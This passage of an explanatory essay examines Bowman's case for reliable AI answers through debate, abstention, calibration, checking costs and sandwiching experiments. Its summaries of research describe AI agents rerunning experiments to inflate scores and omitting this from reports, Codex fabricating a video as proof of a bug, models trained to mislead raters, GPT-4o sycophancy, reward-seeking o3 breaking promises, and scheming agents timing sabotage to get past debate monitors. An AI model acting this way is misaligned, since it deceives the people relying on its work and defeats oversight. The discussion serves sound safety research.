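In Bowman's plan the human judge decides whether to abstain, so people's confidence also has to track whether they are right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with people who had no expertise in the subjects. The participants read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about scientific and technological developments. They chose which of two statements was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

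Accuracy was 61.3% across all judgments and 74.0% among those with a confidence of at least 75. At a cut-off of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgments remained.

So confidence after a debate was informative, but people who rated their confidence at 85 or higher were still wrong a quarter of the time. A cut-off of 85 would keep 276 of 1,000 judgments, about 207 right and 69 wrong. At *t* = 0.9, keeping them scores −414, far worse than discarding them all. Raising the cut-off further might not help much, since going from 75 to 85 improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

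These were online participants, not the heavily trained judges Bowman had in mind. Training probably helps, but it hasn't solved the problem. In an early trial that Bowman described, judges who had worked on debates for several months still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, and Bowman saw no easy way to fix this.

### What if it abstains on the questions that matter?

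The 400 questions answered at 40% coverage might all be ones that an expert could have answered anyway. In that case, a score of +320 would be little evidence of progress toward Bowman's goal. Anyone reporting coverage for such a method should give a separate figure for the hard questions, where coverage may be close to zero.

Abstaining also has a downside when someone has to act. If a company asks whether a new model is safe to release and gets no answer, it still has to decide whether to release it. Abstaining is safer only if the company treats the missing answer as a reason for caution rather than assuming that no problems were found.

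Bowman conceded much of this. If even the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge, then in Bowman's words "we're stuck", and researchers would need another approach if safety depended on such questions. A reliable method might therefore not be enough, but a method that guessed on these questions wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody would know which guesses to believe.

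### Abstention can hide what a model knows

GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% right when *FinCutBench* made it choose one of the four options every time. Blind guessing would get about 25%, so the model had useful information about many of the questions it had declined. Declining was still right for a user who needs 90% reliability, but a user who would find a guess useful even if it's right only about 54% of the time can ask for one, as long as the model labels it as a guess.

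A model may also give up too soon. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about how land had changed over four decades of satellite images. On the questions that needed a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of its attempts and was right in 98.0% of the others. But in a broader group of questions about recognising what had changed, it declined 25 questions on all three attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of those right every time. GPT-6 Astra and two similar models tended to abstain after only two or three steps, mostly without looking at an image, so some of the apparent caution may have been a lack of effort. Developers can catch this by giving the same questions to another model, if someone knows the answers.

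A deceptive model could also say "I don't know" when it does know. This withholds something valuable, though it is less dangerous than a convincing false answer. Bowman's version of debate makes this harder because only the judge can abstain. Training rewards each debater for making the judge more confident in its side, so holding back a good argument loses reward, but this only deters a debater that is trying to win.

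### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

This is the most serious objection, because the questions Bowman cares about are unfamiliar by definition. Terven and colleagues show that a threshold that works on one dataset can fail on another. They calibrated their selector on one set of TriviaQA questions and tested it on another. With the threshold at 0.85, 11.3% of the answers it released were wrong, within the 15% that the threshold implies. When they used it unchanged on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, it answered only 4.3% of them, and 33.8% of those answers were wrong. Automatic grading exaggerated the problem by rejecting some correct answers, but even after a partial human review, there was no clear evidence that the selector did better on NQ-Open than a system that never answered.

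Another test is to ask about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of 200 invented microbial species and told them they could answer "NA" for any unfamiliar species. Overall, the models made up an answer 33.6% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%, and the lowest belonged to gpt-5-nano, one of the smaller models. OpenAI had given a reason why size might matter less here than expected: a small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline to answer a question in it, but a model with a little knowledge has to judge how reliable its answer would be.

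Encouragingly, the add-on built by Nguyen and colleagues also improved decisions on sets of questions it had not trained on. *PhantomBench* found that a model's behaviour on invented concepts predicted its behaviour on rare real ones well. Invented concepts are practical for testing because testers can create as many as they like and always know that the right response is to abstain.

Questions about invented species only test whether a model notices that it has no information. They can't expose a model that is honestly mistaken, like the first one in the coughing example, because it would be confident enough for its answer to pass a confidence threshold. Bowman would rely instead on the judge to check the answer, but Carro and colleagues' results suggest that untrained judges would need a lot of help to check it well.

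### Would anyone build a model that answers less?

Companies that sell chatbots have a reason to make them answer every question, because a chatbot that often says "I don't know" looks worse than its rivals on most public leaderboards. In a 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer a question twice and abstain if it judged that the two answers didn't agree. This cut errors in all four models, but it also cut accuracy, in one case from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared only about the usual accuracy score would turn this safeguard off.

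When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. It helped even when wrong answers carried no penalty, because the models then used the second attempt to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty, since developers can easily ignore a separate test for false answers. They also admit that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a model that is careful when a test gives a confidence threshold might still guess when a patient asks about a drug.

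## What are reliable answers worth in practice?

Bowman's first reason for wanting reliable answers, unrelated to safety, was that much of what people hope to get from more advanced language models depends on answers no person could produce. In the new-disease example, Bowman called a model "pretty useless" if the drug molecules it suggests are unreliable.

How useful an unreliable answer is depends mainly on how hard it is to check. Drug researchers, for example, are used to testing molecules that fail, and many would be happy with a list on which one in ten worked.

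### The cost of checking

Suppose each answer has a probability *p* of being right, and a check that costs *k* always shows whether it is. Someone checks one answer after another until they find a correct one. They pay *k* for the first check, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and they are back where they started. Their average total cost *C* is therefore:

$$C = k + (1-p)\,C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C = \frac{k}{p}$$

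If one answer in ten is right, finding a correct one takes ten checks on average. The search is worthwhile whenever a correct answer is worth more than the effort of ten checks.

Now suppose there is no check, so people have to either act on the answer or ignore it. Acting on a right answer gains *V*, acting on a wrong one loses *L*, and ignoring it gains nothing. Acting pays on average only if:

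$$pV - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{V+L}$$

This is the scoring threshold from the previous section, with real gains and losses instead of points. If a mistake costs 19 times as much as a right answer gains, *p* has to exceed 0.95. Here is how the two situations compare when *L* = 19*V*:

| Chance that an answer is right | Average cost of a correct answer, with checking | Average result of acting on an answer, without checking |
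|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9.1*k* | −16.8*V* |
| 50% | 2*k* | −9*V* |
| 90% | 1.1*k* | −1*V* |
| 95% | 1.05*k* | 0 |
| 99% | 1.01*k* | +0.8*V* |

When people can check answers, most of the benefit comes from improving very unreliable ones, and raising reliability from 90% to 99% saves only about a tenth of a check. If they can't check, greater reliability is valuable only above 95%. Raising it from 11% to 90% is worth nothing, because the sensible choice is still to ignore the answer.

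This affects how much anyone should pay for a method like debate, which Bowman expected to be very expensive to run reliably. If a method adds a cost *d* to each answer and doubles the share that are right, a correct answer costs (*k* + *d*)/2*p* instead of *k*/*p*, which is an improvement only if *d* is less than *k*. So a debate about a molecule is worth holding only if it costs less than testing the molecule. If there is no test, a method that raises reliability from 90% to 99% is worth up to 0.8*V* per answer, which could be a lot of money.

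Often an answer can be checked, but the check is expensive. Someone with a single answer can pay *k* to check it and act only if it is right, which gains *pV* − *k* on average. This is better than acting without a check whenever *k* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*. With *L* = 19*V*, even an answer that is 99% likely to be right is worth checking if the check costs less than 0.19*V*.

People who can't check answers also need to know *p*, the probability that an answer is right, before they act, so calibration matters a great deal to them. Someone who can check answers easily can estimate *p* by checking some and seeing how often they are right.

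### Nine tests for one protein that binds

Protein design is a good test of Bowman's claim because laboratories can check the answers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. For each of five target proteins, laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs attached to it.

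GPT-6.2 used the targets' three-dimensional structures to design small proteins that would bind to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) bound to their targets.

The average combines very different results for different targets. oaoage's Japanese report *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026) gives 18 successes for the target IL-17A and only one for TrkA. If each target had an equal share of the 322 designs, IL-17A took between three and four tests per success and TrkA took about 64.

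Almost nine in ten of the designs failed, but they were still useful because laboratory tests showed which ones worked, so nobody had to trust GPT-6.2. A more reliable model would have helped only by reducing the number of tests. RFdiffusion, a specialised protein design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, as 凤凰网 notes, or about five tests per success. The two models' success rates come from different experiments, but they suggest that the extra reliability would save roughly four tests for each protein that binds.

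Binding is only the first step towards a drug. As oaoage notes, researchers still have to test whether the protein binds only to its target, is stable, has the desired biological effect and is safe. These later tests can cost far more. Suppose a binding test costs $500, a clinical trial costs $50 million, and one candidate in nine passes each. Finding a protein that binds would then cost $4,500 on average, while finding a drug that passes its trial would cost $450 million and expose patients in eight other trials to the risks of drugs that failed.

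Bowman asked for molecules that might be good candidates "to explore", which is a cheap stage of this process where an unreliable model can be very useful. Bowman's claim is much more convincing when the question is whether a drug will help patients, because a wrong answer could waste years.

### A check has to be independent of the model

Answers about software can be even easier to check, though people can still make mistakes when checking them. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex first named a change outside the date range Luu had given it. After one or two more obviously wrong answers, it named a plausible change and wrote that it had confirmed this with a test.

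Luu asked for a video and got a convincing one, which showed the feature working before the change and failing afterwards. But when Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, the video turned out to have been fabricated in an artificial browser environment designed to show the bug. Codex named the right change next, and Luu still considered the whole exercise "a huge time saver".

This is what the formula for checkable answers would predict, since Luu could reject the bad answers quickly. But it only worked because Luu didn't accept the video as a check. Suppose a check passes every right answer and also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The chance that an answer is right, given that it passed, is:

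$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If 11% of answers are right, and a check passes all of those and one in ten of the wrong ones, only 55% of the answers that pass are right. When most answers are wrong, even a fairly good check lets through many mistakes. If the model produces its own evidence, the share of wrong answers that pass can be much higher than one in ten.

### When checking means redoing the work

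Bowman's claim holds where checking is slow, expensive or impossible, and AI research is a documented example. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two AI agents, based on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each of specialised chip time to invent a better way to train a model after pre-training. Epoch compared their inventions with a technique from a recent paper that neither agent had seen.

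Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains after an adjustment for slower training, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Yet both agents wrote reports that implied success.

Two agents, Fable 5 and Sol, had inflated their scores by repeating almost the same training run many times and keeping the best results. This works because scores vary by chance. If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Both agents' transcripts show that they recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its reruns out of its report.

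Owen and Bye say that the reports "weren't directly untrue", but the reports left out that the methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both. Someone who read only the reports would have had little chance of noticing this, because it took going through the transcripts, the training runs and the earlier research to find out. Owen and Bye conclude that people would need to carefully check all of an AI's research, which "undercuts the value of using AI for R&D".

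Much of alignment research also consists of training models and measuring what changed, so it has the same problem, with higher stakes. If a company released a dangerous model because an agent had exaggerated how well a safety technique worked, *L* would be enormous. A low-confidence answer might still suggest an experiment worth running, but it would be a bad basis for releasing a model.

### Grading real work by hand

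Most benchmarks consist of questions that a program can grade, so they can make models look more useful than they are for work that takes a lot of effort to check. Epoch tried to avoid this by testing models on its own work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

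*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on models' attempts at Epoch's work. People graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it, and a person would have to find and fix each mistake.

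Some of the mistakes were hard to spot from the finished work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader would have had to check the experiment's setup to learn that the limit had caused the failures.

New models came out within weeks, but the result was the same. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models produced work that met Epoch's employee standard, not even the two that led its index of benchmark results.

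A long report is likely to contain an error even when each of its claims is probably right. Suppose a report makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that the whole report is right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that to 95%, each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being right. A reader who doesn't know which claims are wrong has to check all 20. Some reports remain useful with a detail wrong, but a single error undermines policy advice that depends on every claim.

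Models have become reliable enough at basic chart-making that Epoch now partly automates it. Hong and colleagues removed this task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. That success rate is probably good enough here, since someone can look at a chart and ask for another one.

### A correct proof that experts still had to interpret

A machine-checked proof lets people trust a theorem without reading the proof, but they may still not know what to do about the theorem. This happened with Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, which protects data using problems about regular grids of points. Cryptographers hope these problems will be too hard for even future quantum computers to solve, and NIST, the US standards agency, has based two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on them.

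AI discovered the main result, a new quantum attack on some of these problems. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that the work was verified in Lean. Anyone responsible for a bank's security needed to know whether the standards were still safe.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack "falls far short" of compromising them. The theorem is about how the attack's cost grows as the system gets larger. For a lattice built from a fixed number of blocks of size *n*, the cost grows roughly like this, where *c* is some constant:

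$$n^{\,c \log_2 n}$$

Both standards use *n* = 256, which gives 2<sup>64*c*</sup> steps. If *c* were 1, that would be 2<sup>64</sup> steps, few enough to be alarming, but if *c* were 16, it would be 2<sup>1024</sup>, more than any computer could ever carry out. A bank therefore can't judge whether to worry from the growth rate, which is the same in both cases.

The panel therefore had to estimate how much computation the attack would actually take, and it did so with help from AI models. It found that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards, and that older attacks needed far less computation. The new speedup also applies as blocks get larger, whereas the standards become more secure by adding blocks. The panel still expected the attack to improve soon and advised users to choose the highest security level they could support.

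A bank that misread the theorem as a reason to delay adopting the new standards would have kept older systems that, according to CIRG, a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies supported a faster move to those standards.

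Anthropic also said it had found no better attacks that run on ordinary computers against mainstream lattice systems. Lean can check an attack that someone has found, but not how thoroughly they looked for others. The panel urged AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each.

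## Would reliable answers reduce deception and sycophancy?

Bowman's other two reasons for wanting reliable answers are about safety. One concerns AI systems that deceive people on purpose:

1. In many of the worst scenarios, the system succeeds by convincing people of something false.
2. A reliable method would let people find out what is true.
3. So the system would have fewer ways to succeed.

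The other concerns training on human feedback:

1. RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of.
2. Raters sometimes approve of a false or flattering answer because they can't tell that the model knows better.
3. Raters who knew how the model understood the situation before they rated its answer would approve of fewer such answers.
4. So training would produce less sycophancy.

In the coughing example, the first argument applies to the model that sells coughing lessons, whose pitch fails if heart patients can reliably find out that coughing won't help them. The second applies to the model that agreed with the user about the uncle. A rater who saw the same model answer "no" when asked neutrally would have a reason to rate its "yes" lower.

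### What raters reward

The second argument depends on raters approving of falsehoods partly out of ignorance, and there is good evidence that they do. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

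The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who stated one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. The workers usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers were not the users being answered, so the agreeing reply wasn't flattering them. They couldn't look anything up, and the agreeing reply fooled some of them.

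Sharma and colleagues also tested how a perfectly informed rater would affect sycophancy. They had a model instructed to be sycophantic write 4,096 replies to each misconception, then compared different ways of picking the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, the system that predicted human preferences for Anthropic's Claude 2 picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An idealised rater that always preferred the truth did so about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets of replies contained no correction.

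That experiment selected among finished replies, whereas *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained on approval. One small model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for the answers it chose. Another small model wrote programs. People then judged whether the answers and programs were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, which they could run and test.

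The researchers used three training signals. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and another imitated the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. The third, used for programs, rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because the raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' errors, before → after | Wrong work that raters accepted, before → after |
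|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on passage questions | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' work barely became more correct, but people approved of it more often. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

The trained models' wrong answers had become more convincing. One answer included invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. In another case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set. Its code was also tidier, and its mistake was easier to find.

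Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether their work was actually correct. These models improved at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This is the best evidence for Bowman's second argument, because the misleading behaviour mostly went away when the researchers changed what the reward measured. But the models were small and are now old, and the raters had little time. The researchers also didn't establish that the models knew their answers were wrong, so the misleading behaviour may not have been deception.

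### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

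The model did well on OpenAI's usual evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy.

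This is strong evidence that approval can reward the wrong thing in a real product, but weaker evidence for Bowman's remedy. Someone who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up for taking their side in a quarrel may not have been told anything false, and they are unlikely to consult a truth-finding tool before clicking. A professional rater might do better. If the model encouraged a user to quit a job on impulse despite an internal assessment that this was a bad idea, a rater who knew about that assessment could mark the response down.

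### Sycophancy from before the ratings

Better ratings might also fail to address the source of the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, agreed with the user's opinions, and gave flattering or evasive advice.

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers after pre-training and before preference training, which uses comparisons of answers as RLHF does. After this imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. For one model, OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreeing with users' opinions came after preference training,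 during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Human ratings may still have contributed indirectly to the sycophancy, because larger models wrote many of the example answers and those models had been through preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues could not trace this, because the developers of the larger models don't publish their full training methods.

Part of the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from is really about how to measure it. A model that rarely changes its answer might be ignoring the user, or it might have been very sure to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated the two by measuring how far the model's own answer leads the one the user suggests:

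$$\text{lead} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

The *push* is how much the user's claim reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose one model assigns 80% probability to its own answer and 10% to the suggested one, a lead of about 2.1, while another assigns them 50% and 25%, a lead of about 0.7. If the user influences both equally, with a push of 1, only the second model would change its answer.

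Tests on 13 versions of open models showed that deferring to claims in a question and giving in to a user's objection have different origins. Models fresh from pre-training already deferred to claims in a question, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, and every version with further training gave in more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the versions with further training abandoned answers they were sure of about as readily as ones they weren't. That looks like compliance, since a model weighing evidence should be harder to move when it is sure.

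Bowman's remedy fits the second habit better, but it could still help with the first. Training can remove a habit it didn't create, and Sharma and colleagues argued that strongly penalising sycophancy in the reward should have trained it out of Claude 2, wherever it came from. Developers could also use a reliable method to check the example answers before a model learns to imitate them. Both 2026 studies used small open models, so the results may differ for the largest commercial ones.

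### Telling the truth because the grader wants it

Even if raters stopped rewarding false answers entirely, a model that aimed only to please them would score the same as one that aimed to tell the truth.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, teaching one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and teaching the other the reverse.

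Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, on a coding task that it could finish only by using it. This is how often the copies broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

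The same trend appeared even on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties, the models' preferences changed much less over training. The trend was clear on some coding tasks and uncertain on others.

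Bowman finds the 9% encouraging because it means even a model that cares mostly about its grader will usually behave honestly if it believes the grader rewards honesty. But the model may stop behaving honestly when it thinks nobody is grading it, or that the grader can't tell whether it is lying. Accurate ratings would remove the reward for lying during training, and training with debate might make the grader harder to fool, but neither would show why the model is telling the truth. Højmark and colleagues also worry that ordinary safety training might only teach such a model what graders reward in a few more situations.

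### Harm that nobody asked about

The first argument also has a gap, because an AI can answer truthfully and still do harm that nobody asks about. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up its payment software. The agent does so, and truthfully says yes when the company asks whether the software is faster and still correct. But it has also copied the customers' card numbers to another server. Other kinds of harm require no persuasion, such as an agent escaping through a hole in a company's security.

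One reply is to routinely ask about everything the agent does. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which two models debate whether each action was the right next step for the task. This turns behaviour into a factual question, so a reliable method for answering questions can also supervise actions. In the payment example, the opposing debater could win by pointing out the copied card numbers. However, debating every action would cost money, and the opponent has to notice what happened.

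Whether debate exposes deception also depends on the question being debated. Owen and Bye examined AI research reports that misled by omission. A debate about whether these reports contained false claims might not have exposed the problem, but a debate about whether they left out anything that would change a reader's conclusion would have been more likely to.

### Steering people with true statements

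A debate can also reach the right verdict but leave the judge with a false impression about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and one debater proves it. That debater has many true facts to choose from and picks those that hint at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right answer about the bridge but also suspects the maintenance crew of neglect, a claim nobody has examined.

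Holland and colleagues proved a version of this for a formal type of debate. One debater reports the probability of each step in a long calculation. The opponent can challenge any report, and the judge then checks that report by sampling. Samples vary by chance, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. A debater can exploit this by shifting every report slightly up to hint at one thing, or slightly down to hint at another. If the shift is Δ and there are *T* steps, the information it conveys about the side issue grows at least in proportion to

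$$\min\{1,\ \Delta^2 T\}$$

Small enough shifts hardly affect the debater's chance of winning. Halving the shift makes it harder to detect, but the debate then has to be four times as long to convey the same amount of information.

The proof has limited practical importance. Even for the least sensitive calculations it covers, the shift has to stay below about 0.0004 to be safe from challenge, and at that size the formula reaches its maximum only after nearly six million steps. The formula also measures how much the judge could learn about the side issue, not whether the judge ends up believing something false, and what the judge learns might be true. The bridge example is more worrying than the theorem because people steer each other every day by choosing which facts to mention, and they need far fewer steps to do it.

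The proposed defence is to let the opponent challenge the average error over the last *W* steps as well as single reports. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, while a steady bias does not. In the formal model, an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and one with a large enough steady bias wins less than 1%. Making the window four times as long halves the smallest bias that the opponent can catch, but gives the judge more work. A bias that cancels out within the window would still go undetected.

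The natural defence for a human judge is to hold a second debate about the maintenance, but that works only if the judge notices that they have formed an opinion about it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, and say they are working on other methods for this.

### When better answers make people careless

People who trust a method more may check it less. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes that people catch in time, and *L* the loss from a mistake that they miss. The average loss per answer is

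$$e\,(1-c)\,L$$

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, people catch 95% of the mistakes, and each uncaught mistake causes a loss of *L*. The average loss per answer is 0.005*L*. If a better method cuts the share of wrong answers to 1% and everyone then stops checking, the average loss doubles to 0.01*L*, even though wrong answers are a tenth as common.

This objection is weakest for the questions Bowman cares about most. If nobody could check the answers, *c* was already close to zero, so cutting the mistakes from 10% to 1% cuts the loss by nine tenths. But people might carry their new trust over to questions they used to check. Buhl and colleagues list this among the risks of a model that advises researchers, whose own work might get worse as they come to rely on it.

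A deceptive system could make things worse by choosing which questions to get wrong. The formula gives every mistake the same weight, but such a system could answer thousands of harmless questions correctly and make its few mistakes on the questions that matter.

### From truthful answers to a safe system

Buhl and colleagues tried to set out everything that would have to hold for truthfulness to make a system safe, by sketching a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the main worry is that it might sabotage the research by producing false results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They train the agent through debate to be honest, which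 the paper defines as giving correct answers.

The argument depends on four claims:

1. Training makes the model play the debate game nearly as well as possible. It has to find the winning strategies in a realistic amount of time, and it must not avoid trying good arguments to stop training from reinforcing them. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.
2. A model that plays nearly as well as possible gives correct answers, apart from a small share of mistakes. This requires judges without systematic blind spots, a faithful simulation of those judges for use in training, and rules under which a debater can't win with a flaw that neither side can find. Small changes in the probabilities also must not change the outcome.
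3. The model stays as truthful in use as it was in training. To ensure this, the developers keep debating its answers and actions and keep retraining it on the results.
4. The remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster. Sabotage has to take more bad actions than the agent can get past the debates in one run, and separate runs must not be able to coordinate.

A low average error rate is not enough to establish the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The agent then averages 10 bad actions per run. If they happen independently, the chance of getting 50 in one run is practically zero. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take 50 bad actions in the fifth. The average would be the same, and the sabotage would succeed in one run out of five. The developers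 therefore need a limit on what the agent can do in its worst run, which they can't infer from its average over all runs.

The third and fourth claims both fail where a single mistake could be catastrophic, because retraining comes too late to undo the mistake. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the approach to such cases, for example by using debate to compare several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They also restrict the agent to questions that don't involve value judgements, which would exclude much of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

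They don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. They add that closing all the technical gaps would still leave open how far honest answers lead to good actions in a model that isn't just pretending to be aligned. Bowman claimed only that reliable answers would leave less room for deception. That is much easier to defend than the claim that reliable answers would make a system safe, and it doesn't require all four of these claims to hold.

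## How can a method be tested when nobody can check the hard answers?

We can only measure how often a method is wrong if someone knows the right answers. But Bowman wants a method for questions whose answers nobody knows, so any question that can serve as a test is one people could answer without the method. No experiment gets around this completely. Researchers instead simulate the problem with questions whose answers are known, but not to the people using the method.

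### Sandwiching

The best-known design places a model between two groups of people, one that knows less than the model about a subject and one that knows more. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*. In Cotra's medical example, people without medical training ask a model for advice. They can use any technique except asking clinicians for help or reading anything clinicians have written. Clinicians examine the advice only after the untrained people are convinced it is good and have stopped.

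These non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model that knew more than any human, except that experts can tell them afterwards whether the model misled them. Bowman and colleagues hoped researchers would repeat the exercise with better techniques until non-experts answered correctly on the first attempt in many subjects and the experts had nothing left to correct.

Their 2022 experiment was a simplified version in which the only technique was chatting with the model. Five people answered questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice exams for students and professionals. Five others answered questions from QuALITY about short stories, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

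| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit | 90.0% (a guess) | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, so they weren't simply deferring to it. But the experiment was very small, with averages covering only four people per task. The researchers left out one person from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and had also beaten the model. That is reasonable, since someone who beats the model doesn't count as a non-expert for this purpose.

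However, the combined vote was overconfident. It reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 89 of the QuALITY questions and 84 of the MMLU questions, and it was right on 88% and 81% of these. That is about 11 and 16 wrong answers, where 99% confidence should have produced about one in each set. Some participants knew too little to object to false claims that sounded plausible, and accepted them.

The participants also saw the right answer after each attempt, so they could learn which tricks worked. Nobody would have this feedback on a truly hard question. Bowman and colleagues admit that providing it removed a major part of the problem, which is recognising when a method is reliable enough to use.

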